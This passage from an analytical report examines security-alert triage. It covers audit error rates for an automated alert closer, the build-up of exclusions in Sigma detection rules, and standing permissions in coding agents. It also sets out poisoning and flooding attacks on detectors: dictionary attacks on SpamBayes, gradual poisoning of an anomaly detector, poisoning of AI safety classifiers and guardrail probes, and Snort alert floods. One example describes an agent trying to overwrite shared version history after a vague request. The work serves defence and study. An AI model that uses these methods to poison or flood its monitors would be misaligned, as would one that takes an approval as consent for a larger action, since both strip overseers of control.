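The sample represents each kind of alert equally, however common it is. This helps reveal errors in rare kinds but can distort the overall error rate. Suppose AACT closes 9,900 alerts of a common kind, 0.1% of them wrongly, and 100 of a rare kind, 10% of them wrongly. The true error rate is about 0.2%, but a sample split evenly between the two would give an error rate of about 5%. Statisticians correct for this by weighting each kind by its number of alerts. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether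 they did this.

The meaning of the 1.36% also depends on its denominator. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) distinguishes the false negative rate from the negative predictive value, which is the share of dismissed alerts that really are benign. An audit of closed alerts directly measures the negative predictive value, but calculating the false negative rate also requires the number of real threats among the alerts that weren't closed.

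If 1.36% of AACT's closures were wrong, it wrongly closed about 26,000 alerts in six months. If it closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, the number is probably nearer 6,000, assuming that analysts investigated 34% of the alerts they saw, as in the data used to develop the system. "False negative rate" normally has the second meaning, but the researchers don't show how they calculated the live figure. They say this is less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, which could fit either reading, depending on the number of customers.

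The analysts who check the sample may not be fully independent of AACT either. Their screens show a threat score from 0 to 10 with the main reasons for it, such as how often colleagues investigated similar alerts. If the score also appears on the sampled alerts, it could influence the verdicts used to test it.

Hiding the score still wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the analysts share. Suppose they all believe, as in the earlier scanner example, that scans from inside a network are harmless. They close all these alerts without investigating, so the investigation rate falls to zero and AACT starts closing the alerts automatically. Analysts still review a sample of them, but they close those too. The audit then records no errors for this kind of alert, however many of the scans come from intruders.

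The worst misses that Sophos found involved analysts' mistakes. For nearly all the threats behind wrongly closed alerts, the same event set off other alerts that AACT passed on. The two exceptions were both traced to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. These errors were discovered only because someone reported them afterwards.

Turcotte and colleagues say that customers report most mislabelled alerts, so the labels are correct by the time the model retrains. But they can only count the mistakes that somebody discovered, and customers are unlikely to question an alert they never heard about. Corrections can also come too late for the investigation rates, which include new verdicts within minutes.

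The researchers suggest giving more weight to verdicts from experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts agree on. But weighting agreement would also make AACT more confident in mistakes that analysts share.

A test with known attacks doesn't rely on analysts to judge what was harmful. Turcotte and colleagues ran one on a public dataset of 2.7 million alerts from eight simulated networks. AACT missed 9% of the alerts caused by attacks, compared with 12% for a simple method that used only the past rate for each kind of alert. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the live result, because the threshold and the alerts differed. In the simulation, AACT also received the correct verdict on every earlier alert within 16 minutes, so the result shows how the method works when analysts never make mistakes.

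Even a detector's agreement with analysts can decline over time. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tuned an AI system to catch every alert that analysts at one large company had escalated in a set of past cases, but it caught only 81% of escalated alerts in one of four later tests.

### Attacks that raised no alert

The supercomputing centre's records show how a SOC can learn about attacks that its detector missed. During the four years, its staff wrote reports on 11 successful attacks, using both alerts and evidence from outside the alert system. Four of the 11 had set off no relevant network alert. In those four, intruders used stolen accounts to take passwords or data, send phishing emails, or mine cryptocurrency. Network users noticed two of them, and the SOC learned of the other two from other people or tools.

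Analysts gave no wrong verdicts on these four attacks, because they had nothing to review. Seven detected out of 11 suggests a recall of 64%, but 11 attacks are too few for a reliable estimate. The count also leaves out the centre's other detectors, which Yang and colleagues couldn't study, and any attack that nobody noticed, so the true recall of the network alerts could be lower.

Even when alerts appeared, most came after the attacker had got in. In the database intrusion, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the break-in, when the attacker began scanning other networks from the server. If the attacker had not done this, there might have been no alert. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11 a.m.

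The reports give both a start date and a discovery date for 96 attacks since 2002. The SOC discovered 63 of these on the day they began, but a few went unnoticed for more than 300 days. Any miss rate the SOC calculated in the meantime would have left them out. Nearly all the long delays date from before 2011, when the centre improved its monitoring and hired more staff. These changes probably made detection faster, but the records would look much the same if some slow, quiet attacks were still undiscovered.

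The reports helped the SOC improve its detector. After an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off an alert, staff wrote a rule for that behaviour. An alert later caught someone mining Bitcoin from an internal account.

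## How exclusions and standing permissions accumulate

Analysts can write a new rule when they learn of a missed attack, or add an exclusion to an existing rule when they tire of a false alarm. Each exclusion is recorded as a line of text, so researchers can count both the exclusions analysts add and the ones they later remove.

Most companies keep their detection rules secret because a list of what they don't watch for would help an attacker, so researchers have studied Sigma, a public collection of rules that security staff from many organisations contribute to. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern in computer logs, and software translates it for whichever monitoring product an organisation uses.

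Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, followed 6,859 rules from Sigma and a similar collection run by the company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of them. Between a quarter and a third of the rules alternated between catching more and raising fewer false alarms. When maintainers reversed a change to a Sigma rule, they did so within about five days half the time. This figure covers only reversed changes, so it leaves out exclusions that maintainers added years ago and never touched again.

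### Nine years of exclusions in public rules

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked Sigma's exclusions, including those that nobody reversed. A Sigma rule with an exclusion fires when a log record matches a "selection" and doesn't match a "filter". One rule raises an alert when an account deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the Defender antivirus program. Defender's upgrades do this too, so in December 2022 a maintainer added a filter for machine accounts and a comment explaining why. The rule gives no date or condition for reconsidering the filter.

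The researchers compared successive versions of 2,355 rules, a total of 8,234 revisions between December 2016 and April 2026. For each version they counted the exclusion conditions, the individual values listed inside those conditions, and the conditions that select what the rule looks for. They counted a revision as adding an exclusion if the number of exclusion conditions rose, or if that number stayed the same and the number of listed values rose. In either case, the number of selecting conditions could not also rise. This requirement leaves out revisions that extend a rule to a new kind of event and add a filter to make the extension usable.

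By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for each withdrawal. In 31% of the additions, the maintainer only lengthened an existing list, which a comparison of the rules' structure would miss. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and only 37 wider, so a few busy rules don't explain the imbalance. The average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from less than 0.1 in the early years to 0.57 by 2026, so growth of the collection doesn't explain it either.

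One of the researchers checked the test by labelling 120 revisions by hand, without seeing the maintainers' notes. Of the 58 revisions that the test had counted as additions and the researcher could classify, 48 were real additions (83%). At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions the test counted would be real. The researchers also estimate that the test found 91% of all additions, but this is less certain because it relies on finding no missed additions in a sample of 13 revisions from a group of 5,861. A group with many missed additions could easily produce such a sample. The hand labels don't show whether the 304 withdrawals were real.

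The maintainers' notes are independent evidence that the test mostly finds what it is meant to find. Words such as "false positive" and "noisy" appear in 31% of the notes that the researchers could match to an added exclusion, and in 3% of the notes for revisions that neither added nor removed one.

The researchers estimated how long exclusions last with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts recent exclusions for as long as they have been observed. An estimated 96.6% of exclusions last at least one month, 89.9% at least one year and 86.7% at least three years. About half of the removals happened within the first six months, and hardly any after two years. Even if exclusions were removed at the average rate of the first three years, half would still be in place after about 15 years.

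The test for removal is crude. It records an exclusion as gone when the rule's counts return to their level before someone added it. This can overstate removals, because withdrawing a different exclusion also lowers the counts. It can also miss removals, although Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say it can only overstate them. For example, if a rule gains one exclusion, then two more together, and later loses the first, the count never returns to its level before either addition. The 86.7% could therefore be too high or too low, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

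We found no sign that maintainers are quicker to revisit the riskiest exclusions, where no other rule would catch the attack. Sigma rules are labelled using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 84 of the 329 techniques in the collection have only one rule. Of the exclusions on those rules, 63 of 71 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some backup. The difference is well within chance, though with only eight removals in the smaller group, we could have missed a moderate effect.

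### One rule with 27 exclusions

Windows can keep "shadow copies", snapshots of a disk from which people can restore lost files. Ransomware typically tampers with them just before it encrypts the original files. One Sigma rule raises an alert when a program loads a component for handling shadow copies. Backup software also loads this component every day.

Maintainers gave this rule 27 exclusions, and 24 were still in force in April 2026. They removed the other three without really reconsidering them. In June 2022, for instance, a maintainer deleted two program names and put them back the same day with a backslash in front. The researchers' test counts such respellings as withdrawals, so the true ratio of additions to withdrawals may be higher than 5.4.

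For the first 15 months, every exclusion named a particular program. In October 2022, a maintainer exempted three whole folders, including the two "Program Files" folders where Windows keeps most installed applications. According to a comment in the rule, whoever deploys it should replace the placeholder folder with the exact applications they use. Three and a half years later, the public version still had the placeholder. An intruder needs elevated privileges to put a program in those folders, but the rule doesn't apply to any program there.

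### Why removing is nobody's task

The maintainer who exempted those folders had few good alternatives. Maintainers can rarely remove the harmless software that triggers a rule. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes time and testing, and it may be impossible if harmless and harmful activity look alike in the logs. Lowering the alert's priority leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule gives up its protection. Adding an exclusion takes almost no effort by comparison. In many older rules, one line applies every filter whose name starts with a given prefix, so a maintainer can add another filter without editing anything else.

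To remove an exclusion, somebody has to find out why it was added, whether that reason still holds, and whether anything now depends on it. Nothing prompts them to do this. People usually review a rule because it has fired, and the exclusion stops the alerts that would have led to a review. The rule still fires on other things, so it appears to be working. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't test this explanation, but it fits the timing of the removals, most of which happened while the person who added the exclusion could still remember it.

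People also silence warnings they believe are correct. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined how programmers switch off warnings from bug-finding tools. Only a minor share of these exclusions were for false positives, and many of the others put off a problem that the programmers would have to deal with later. If security staff behave similarly, a system that treats every exclusion as a "safe" verdict will learn from some wrong labels.

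### How easily something harmful could match

An exclusion does damage only if something harmful can match it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 5,336 excluded values that name a file or folder. A program without special privileges could match 64.1% of them, because they depend on a name or location that any program can choose. Matching another 33% requires permission to write to a protected system folder. The 64.1% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the analysis took each value separately and some exclusions apply only when several conditions hold at once.

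An overworked team can use these categories to decide which values to review first. The researchers would start with the 657 values, about 12% of the total, that are both broad and easy to meet. They would leave alone the 18% that name one specific file in a protected place. In one revision they examined, a maintainer had already replaced five loosely written exclusions with three precise ones, though no process required it.

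Many of the exclusions are correct, and the study found no evidence that an attacker had used any of them. Public rules also differ from the ones organisations run. A company may delete some of Sigma's exclusions and add many of its own. Its list could be longer than Sigma's and still be better justified, because its staff know which software they use. But a company that copies the public rules without reading them also gets exclusions for software it has never installed.

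### Standing permissions in coding agents

Users of coding agents write exclusions too, usually without a second person to check them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. It also reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, so Anthropic considers these rules nearly as broad as allowing every command.

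Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week, which resembles the build-up in Sigma, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often users delete a rule. The trend may have changed since August, when auto mode became the default for most subscribers and removed most of the prompts that lead people to write rules.

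According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user chooses "don't ask again" for a line that chains several commands together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needs approval, up to five. Some handwritten rules also cover more than they seem to. For example, a rule for a tool that launches other programs inside a development environment also allows that tool to launch a command that deletes files.

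People may choose broad permissions partly because the prompt offers no narrower option. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The researchers then compared an ordinary "Always Allow" button, which covers everything a tool can do, with one limited to a stated boundary. Participants chose the limited version in 46% of their decisions and the unlimited one in 13%. The limited button therefore produced more standing permissions, but each covered less. A sample of 16 is too small to estimate the size of the effect among users in general.

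People who set rules before any prompt has interrupted them may be more cautious. In the experiment on permission policies, participants without a software background chose "ask me each time" for 114 of their 140 rules, but this didn't protect them much. In this group, 148 actions went ahead despite overstepping the request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* attributes only 15 of them to standing "allow" rules. Participants had approved the other 133 when asked. Deleting a standing permission therefore helps only if the person answers the renewed prompts with some care.

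### Why auto mode sets the broadest rules aside

Commands that match a user's allow rules skip the classifier, so a rule allowing all Python programs would exempt some of the commands that can do the most damage. When a session enters auto mode, the program therefore suspends rules that allow any shell command, any use of an interpreter, or any script run through a package manager. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply.

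Anthropic acknowledges that this protection has gaps, because no list of dangerous rules can be complete. A narrow rule can also let through a harmful option that its author didn't foresee. Users can close that gap with a setting that suspends all their shell rules, but harmless commands then have to wait for the classifier too. The broad rules also stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. A setup command offers to delete some of them, which is one of the few times users are prompted to clean up.

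Even when nobody saves a rule, the classifier sometimes mistakes a request or one earlier approval for consent to a larger action. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to overwrite the shared version history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It doesn't say how many such mistakes it examined.

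One approval is weak evidence about the next action because people's answers depend on the details. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* found that users' decisions varied with how sensitive the data were and who would receive them. Someone who lets an agent send a report to a colleague hasn't agreed to let the agent publish it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier should treat an approval given in conversation as covering one action, unless the user says it is a standing approval. The user must also name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch that the agent will overwrite. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how often the classifier follows these rules.

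Prohibitions can be less durable than permissions. If a user types "don't push", the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each action. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction. A saved "don't ask again" rule doesn't depend on the conversation. To make a prohibition last as long, the user has to write it as a rule.

### Inspecting, dating and expiring a verdict

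Exclusions are easier to manage than retrained weights, at least in principle:

| | Exclusion | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Anyone with access can read and list them | No one can read a single verdict out of the weights |
| Date | Version history or a date field shows the age | Training examples can carry dates, but their effects can't |
| Expire | One line can lapse while the rest stay | Dropping old examples means retraining the whole model |

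In the intensive-care simulations, discarding old records made the model worse, because the oldest records were the ones with correct labels. Age is a better reason to review an exclusion than to discard a record, since the software or task the exclusion was made for may no longer exist.

Many systems let users choose whether an exclusion expires. The security company Elastic lets analysts attach a comment and an expiry date to an exclusion, but both are optional. Microsoft's email system can delete some permissions automatically. When an administrator allows a sender that the filter keeps blocking, the system records when it last used that permission. Once the filter has learned that the sender is harmless, the system stops updating the date and can delete the permission 45 days later. Mail keeps arriving because the filter now accepts the sender. But the decision to allow the sender is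 then stored in the filter, where it is much harder to find than in a list that people can read.

Expiry doesn't work well when a sender carries both legitimate messages and phishing. Bennett (2025), in *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, a question on a Microsoft support forum, described this problem with DocuSign, a document-signing service that criminals also use for phishing. Bennett's company needs DocuSign messages, but every 45 days the permission lapsed, staff stopped getting them, and Bennett had to allow them again. An administrator in that position will probably renew the permission by habit, so the expiry date interrupts mail without prompting a real review. A permission that expires only when unused can last too long, because an attacker who uses it regularly will keep it active.

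It may be better for an AI agent's permissions to expire at the end of a task than on a set date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permissions that were right when the user gave them but have since become outdated or too broad. An action that made sense as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. The proposed remedies include limiting how often an agent can use a permission and requiring fresh approval at set points. But asking for approval too often tires people and leads them to grant broad permissions again.

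*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that ties each permission to part of a task. In its example, an agent must add a time limit to one file of a program and carry the change over to a second file. At first the agent can reach only the first file and the relevant tests. When it requests the second file, the system checks the request against limits set in advance and grants access. The system withdraws that access when the agent finishes that part of the work, so nobody has to remember to do it.

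## Experiments in poisoning a filter and provoking false alarms

An attack can get through because of an exclusion that someone added in good faith or a verdict from a reviewer who has stopped reading the alerts. An adversary can try to cause such mistakes, for example by making the detector raise false alarms.

An adversary can gain from false alarms even though they let nothing harmful through directly, because people who notice a system failing may lose confidence in it and abandon it, as *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out. Poisoning corrupts what the detector learns, so that it flags harmless items until its operator loosens it or switches it off. Flooding sets off so many alarms, without changing the detector, that reviewers stop paying attention or silence them. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* calls an adversary who floods,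 perhaps as a prelude to another attack, a "Nuisance".

Either way, the adversary needs people to react badly to the false alarms. Most of the experiments stop just before that point.

### Teaching a spam filter to distrust ordinary words

In 2006, the computer scientists Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described how to trick Autograph, a system that writes its own rules for blocking worms (programs that spread themselves across a network), into blocking legitimate traffic. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. It learns from messages already labelled as spam or legitimate, and gives every word a score between 0 and 1. If p is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and q is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, then

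word score = p / (p + q)

SpamBayes gives a word a score of 1 if it appears only in spam and 0 if it appears only in legitimate mail. It then adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen towards a preset value. To judge a new message, it combines up to 150 of the most extreme word scores into a message score. By default, it treats the message as legitimate if that score is 0.15 or less, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

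The attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. Training the filter on these messages as spam makes it associate words such as "meeting" with spam. The table shows the effect on three words, using invented counts for a training set of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The attacker adds 101 messages, or 1% of the total. The scores leave out the adjustment for rare words.

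| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "meeting" | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| A client's name | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

The filter's scores for very common words hardly change. The largest changes are to fairly rare words that previously indicated a genuine message, so the filter loses its best evidence of legitimacy.

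Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of about 92,000 emails, mostly from the archives of the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried two word lists: an English dictionary of about 98,600 words, and the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. It made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages.

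The 1% figure is a share of messages, and each attack message is enormous. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, it would still make up roughly three quarters of all the words in the training data. A limit on message length might therefore stop the simplest version of the attack, though the researchers say an attacker could adapt to such checks.

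The attack works even when every label is correct. The researchers assumed that the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam, which is the correct label. A user who labels every message correctly therefore supplies the training data the attacker wants. More attentive reviewers would help against the errors described in earlier sections, but they wouldn't prevent this attack.

### Blocking one particular message

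An attacker may prefer to block a single message and leave the filter working otherwise. In the researchers' example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid, so he sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. The filter learns to associate those words with spam, so the bid goes into the junk folder.

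In this targeted attack, the attacker's messages made up more than 1% of the training messages. In the main test, the attacker sent 300 messages to someone whose filter had trained on 5,000, adding about 6%. (The paper gives 16%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The researchers chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and varied the share of each target's words that the attacker guessed. Guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. In another test, the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half the words, and the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

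The attacker needs only partial knowledge because the score of a correctly guessed word rises sharply, while the scores of words the attacker left out fall only slightly.

The targeted attack does its harm as soon as the filter blocks the message. The untargeted attack needs several more steps before the attacker gains anything:

1. The attacker's messages enter the training data.
2. The filter learns from them and starts blocking legitimate mail.
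3. The user switches the filter off, or searches the junk folder for missing messages.
4. The user sees the attacker's spam.

Nelson and colleagues tested only the second step and assumed the other three. They give plausible ways the first could happen, such as an organisation retraining every week on all the mail it receives. The attack had little effect on how the filter treated spam, so the attacker's advertisements would still have gone to the junk folder until the user intervened. People would probably give up on a filter that misclassifies a third of their real mail, but the experiment involved no users.

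In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data of a current AI safety classifier could raise its false positive rate on targeted harmless prompts to up to 100%.

### Two defences and their costs

Nelson and colleagues first tried a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures how a new message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it. The defence trains one small filter on 20 existing messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then tests both on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new message if adding it made the results much worse.

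In a small trial, this method caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the test filter's correct decisions on legitimate mail by at least 6.8, out of about 25, while no ordinary spam message reduced them by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two numbers therefore separated the two kinds of message.

The defence failed against the targeted attack. It can only detect damage to the filtering of messages it already has, and the contractor's spam targets one that hasn't arrived yet. Testing is also slow, because each candidate message needs several rounds of training, and it requires correctly labelled messages that the attacker hasn't contaminated. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is fairly narrow. A genuine example of a new kind of spam could look harmful when judged against old mail, and discarding it would leave the filter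 less able to adapt.

The second defence moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the filter might still rank most spam above most legitimate mail. The defence trains a filter on half the training data, scores the other half, and picks the thresholds that best separate the two kinds of mail.

This worked for legitimate mail, none of which the filter classified as spam, although it marked a moderate amount as unsure. But the filter also classified almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages. A user who reads the unsure folder would have to sort the spam by hand. The defence thus automatically does part of what the attacker hoped a frustrated user would do, which is to loosen the filter until the user sees spam again.

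An attacker may also be able to tamper with the examples used to reset a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied detectors that read a language model's internal activity. When the developer updates the language model, a detector that keeps its old threshold can flag too many harmless prompts. In one case, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. Resetting the threshold with a stored set of harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. But when the researchers poisoned 1% of the stored set, the reset detector flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, a failure that did not depend on reviewer fatigue.

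### Moving an anomaly detector a little at a time

Unlike SpamBayes, which learns from labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail, an anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and flags anything too different from it. Normal activity changes, so the detector has to keep learning, often from data that nobody has checked. An attacker can exploit this by sending slightly unusual traffic that the detector still accepts. Once the detector has learned from that traffic, the attacker can send traffic that is slightly more unusual.

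This kind of poisoning is meant to make the filter miss things it should flag. As a side effect, it also causes false alarms, which are important because they can reveal the attack.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov worked out how much effort the attack takes against a very simple detector. The detector treats each item of traffic as a point in space and flags any new point further than a fixed distance r from the centroid, which is the average of its n training points. The attacker's best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. Each point moves the centroid in that direction, until the real attack falls inside the region.

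Let D be how far the centroid has moved, measured in units of r, and i the number of points the attacker has added. If the detector keeps a window of fixed size and discards an old point whenever it learns a new one, then typically

D = i / n

If it keeps every point, each new one matters less than the last, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so the attacker needs at least i = n × (e^D − 1) points

The table compares the two for a detector that starts with 1,000 points, if the attacker supplies all the new data.

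| Distance to move the centroid | Points needed if old data is discarded | Points needed if all data is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 r | 180 | 197 |
| 1 r | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 r | 3,000 | 19,086 |

Keeping old data makes it extremely hard for an attacker to move the accepted region far, which fits the hospital simulations, where models that kept their original records deteriorated most slowly. But it hardly affects short moves, and these were enough in practice. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, using ordinary web traffic recorded at a German research institute, and found that the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 r beyond the edge of the accepted region.

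### What a cap on false positives guarantees

An attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Suppose a share ν of it comes from the attacker and the rest from ordinary users. Each of the attacker's points pushes the centroid forward by r/n. Each ordinary point pulls it back, on average by D × r/n, so the pull gets stronger as the centroid moves away. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, which gives a limit that the attacker can't expect to pass however long the attack lasts:

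D ≤ ν / (1 − ν)

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centroid by about 0.053 r and no further.

This argument assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary traffic. In reality, as the centroid moves, some ordinary points on the far side fall outside the accepted region. The detector raises false alarms about them and doesn't learn from them, so they stop pulling it back. If enough of them drop out, the centroid can move quickly. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that if the false positive rate goes above a cap α, the system restores a safe earlier version and suspends learning. The limit then becomes

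D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, capping the false-alarm rate at 0.5% gives a limit of 0.058 r, only slightly worse than with no false alarms. A cap of 2.5% gives 0.080 r.

Rearranging the first limit gives the minimum share of traffic an attacker must supply to move the centroid by D, which is D / (1 + D). For the 20 web attacks, this minimum ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% of all traffic. Kloft and Laskov tested the prediction in a simulation of an attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%. The poisoning succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

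Supplying 15% of the traffic is expensive on a busy website but may cost very little on a quiet one. The limit also applies only to one simple detector whose ordinary traffic doesn't change over time, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a neural network or a site whose users are changing their habits.

An attacker's influence depends on their share of the training data, which can be much larger than their share of all activity. In the earlier example of a coding agent, the detector flagged 278 of 10,000 actions. Someone who adds 100 actions that are certain to be flagged supplies 1% of all actions but 26% of the alerts. If the detector retrains only on reviewed alerts, about a quarter of its new training data comes from the attacker.

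The cap depends on an accurate estimate of the false positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, perhaps for 24 hours, and estimating the rate before the detector learns from it. Someone still has to establish which of the flagged items were harmless. An attacker could also set off enough false alarms to exceed the cap, which would stop the detector from learning about new threats. Kloft and Laskov do not analyze attacks that send junk to cause false alarms.

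Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured missed attacks directly in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. Their detector monitored Abilene, a high-speed network with 12 hubs, and learned the main patterns in how traffic varied across its links. An attacker who controlled one hub added meaningless traffic in irregular amounts along one route. After a week, the detector treated large swings on this route as normal and was more likely to miss an attack that overloaded it.

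On clean data, the detector missed 4% of such attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the route's links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The researchers also tried a slower version, which they called "Boiling Frog". After increasing the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, about 16% in all, the attacker had a 50% chance of going undetected. Making the detector learn more patterns didn't help, but the group later developed a defence, described in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

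Unlike the SpamBayes study, these experiments can trace poisoning through to a missed attack, because no person is involved between the detector's learning and the miss.

### Flooding the people who read the alarms

An attacker can provoke a flood of false alarms even from a detector that doesn't learn. Many network monitors compare traffic with a list of signatures, which describe known attacks. Anyone who can read the list can send harmless traffic that matches it.

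Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, provoked false alarms in Snort, a free monitoring program whose signatures are public. Their tool imitated almost every signature in Snort's rule files and could set off several hundred different alarms. They called the technique "squealing" and listed several uses for it, such as hiding a real attack among false ones, making an innocent party look guilty, or discrediting the monitor's records as evidence.

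Of the uses for false alarms that Patton and colleagues describe, target conditioning is the closest to a feedback loop. An attacker repeatedly causes some harmless activity that sets off an alarm. The administrator investigates, correctly finds nothing wrong, and marks the alarm as a false positive. After enough repetitions, the administrator ignores the alarm or filters it out. The attacker then uses the same kind of activity to break in. Patton and colleagues tested only whether an attacker could cause the alarms, and describe the rest as a possibility.

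A second tool from the same period, Stick, was built to set off large numbers of false alarms. Its creator, Giovanni, describes the target in *Fun with Packets* as "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal number of alarms, so a flood of false ones makes the real one impossible to find. Stick set off more than 450 alarms within two seconds. At that rate, it would take about a minute to produce the 13,800 alerts that the supercomputing centre in Illinois left for its staff each day.

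Stick relies on overload, which is different from fatigue. Suppose a team can examine 500 alerts a day and normally gets 400, one of them real. An attacker adds 9,600 false alarms that look like the others. If the team picks alerts at random, it has a 5% chance of examining the real one, even if everyone is rested and careful. In practice, teams sort alerts by priority, so the flood works best if its alarms look at least as serious as the attack. Overload ends when the flood does, but an exclusion or a habit of ignoring an alarm can last much longer.

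Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise the flood of false alarms from a Stick attack and soon develop countermeasures. They considered a slow trickle of believable false alarms more insidious.

### Fewer false alarms from better checks

Stick and similar tools worked because Snort checked each packet (a small unit of network traffic) separately. Computers normally exchange short setup messages before they send data, and the fake attacks skipped this step. A monitor that tracks connections can ignore data that arrives without the setup messages.

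In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) used their own tool to reliably trigger the right alarm for 949 of Snort's 1,243 rules. Turning on Snort's connection tracking, which was off by default, eliminated all the false alarms from connection-based traffic, which accounted for 739 of the 949. The other 210 remained because they used traffic that requires no handshake. An attacker could also get around the check by opening real connections first, though this takes more effort and makes the source of the traffic harder to hide.

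Mutz and colleagues sent the same fake attacks to a commercial monitor, Symantec's Net Prowler, which raised an alert for only about 11% of them. The rate was low because Net Prowler didn't check for those attacks, not because it was better at telling fake attacks from real ones. When the researchers tried seven kinds of real attack, Net Prowler detected two, while Snort detected all seven. An operator who chose a detector by how well it resisted a flood of fake attacks could easily end up with one that misses more real attacks.

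The tests also exposed a way to disguise a serious attack as a minor one. The version of Snort tested reported only the first rule that a packet matched. The researchers changed a working attack so that it also matched a low-priority rule, and Snort reported only the minor event. So an attacker can control which alert a reviewer gets. It is an assumption that reviewers would then have ignored the alert, but a reasonable one for staff who have time only for the most serious alerts.

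### Which steps anyone has tested

None of these experiments included the people the floods were meant to wear down. Huang and Zhu (2021) note in *RADAMS* that earlier tools also tested weaknesses in detectors rather than in human attention. To study attention, they built a mathematical model of an industrial control room. In one of their examples, an attacker makes repeated failed attempts to log in to a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The operators are too busy with the login alerts to respond to the temperature alarm in time.

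The model includes operators' expertise, stress and efficiency, and draws on psychological findings such as the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that people perform best under moderate pressure. Huang and Zhu simulated a defence that makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that operators can finish dealing with the others. This reduced the risk from floods by up to 20%. They also found that the most destructive floods could be too expensive for attackers. The operators were simulated, so these results depend on how well the model describes real ones.

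| Step in a flooding attack | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The attacker sets off false alarms at will | Tested on real monitoring software |
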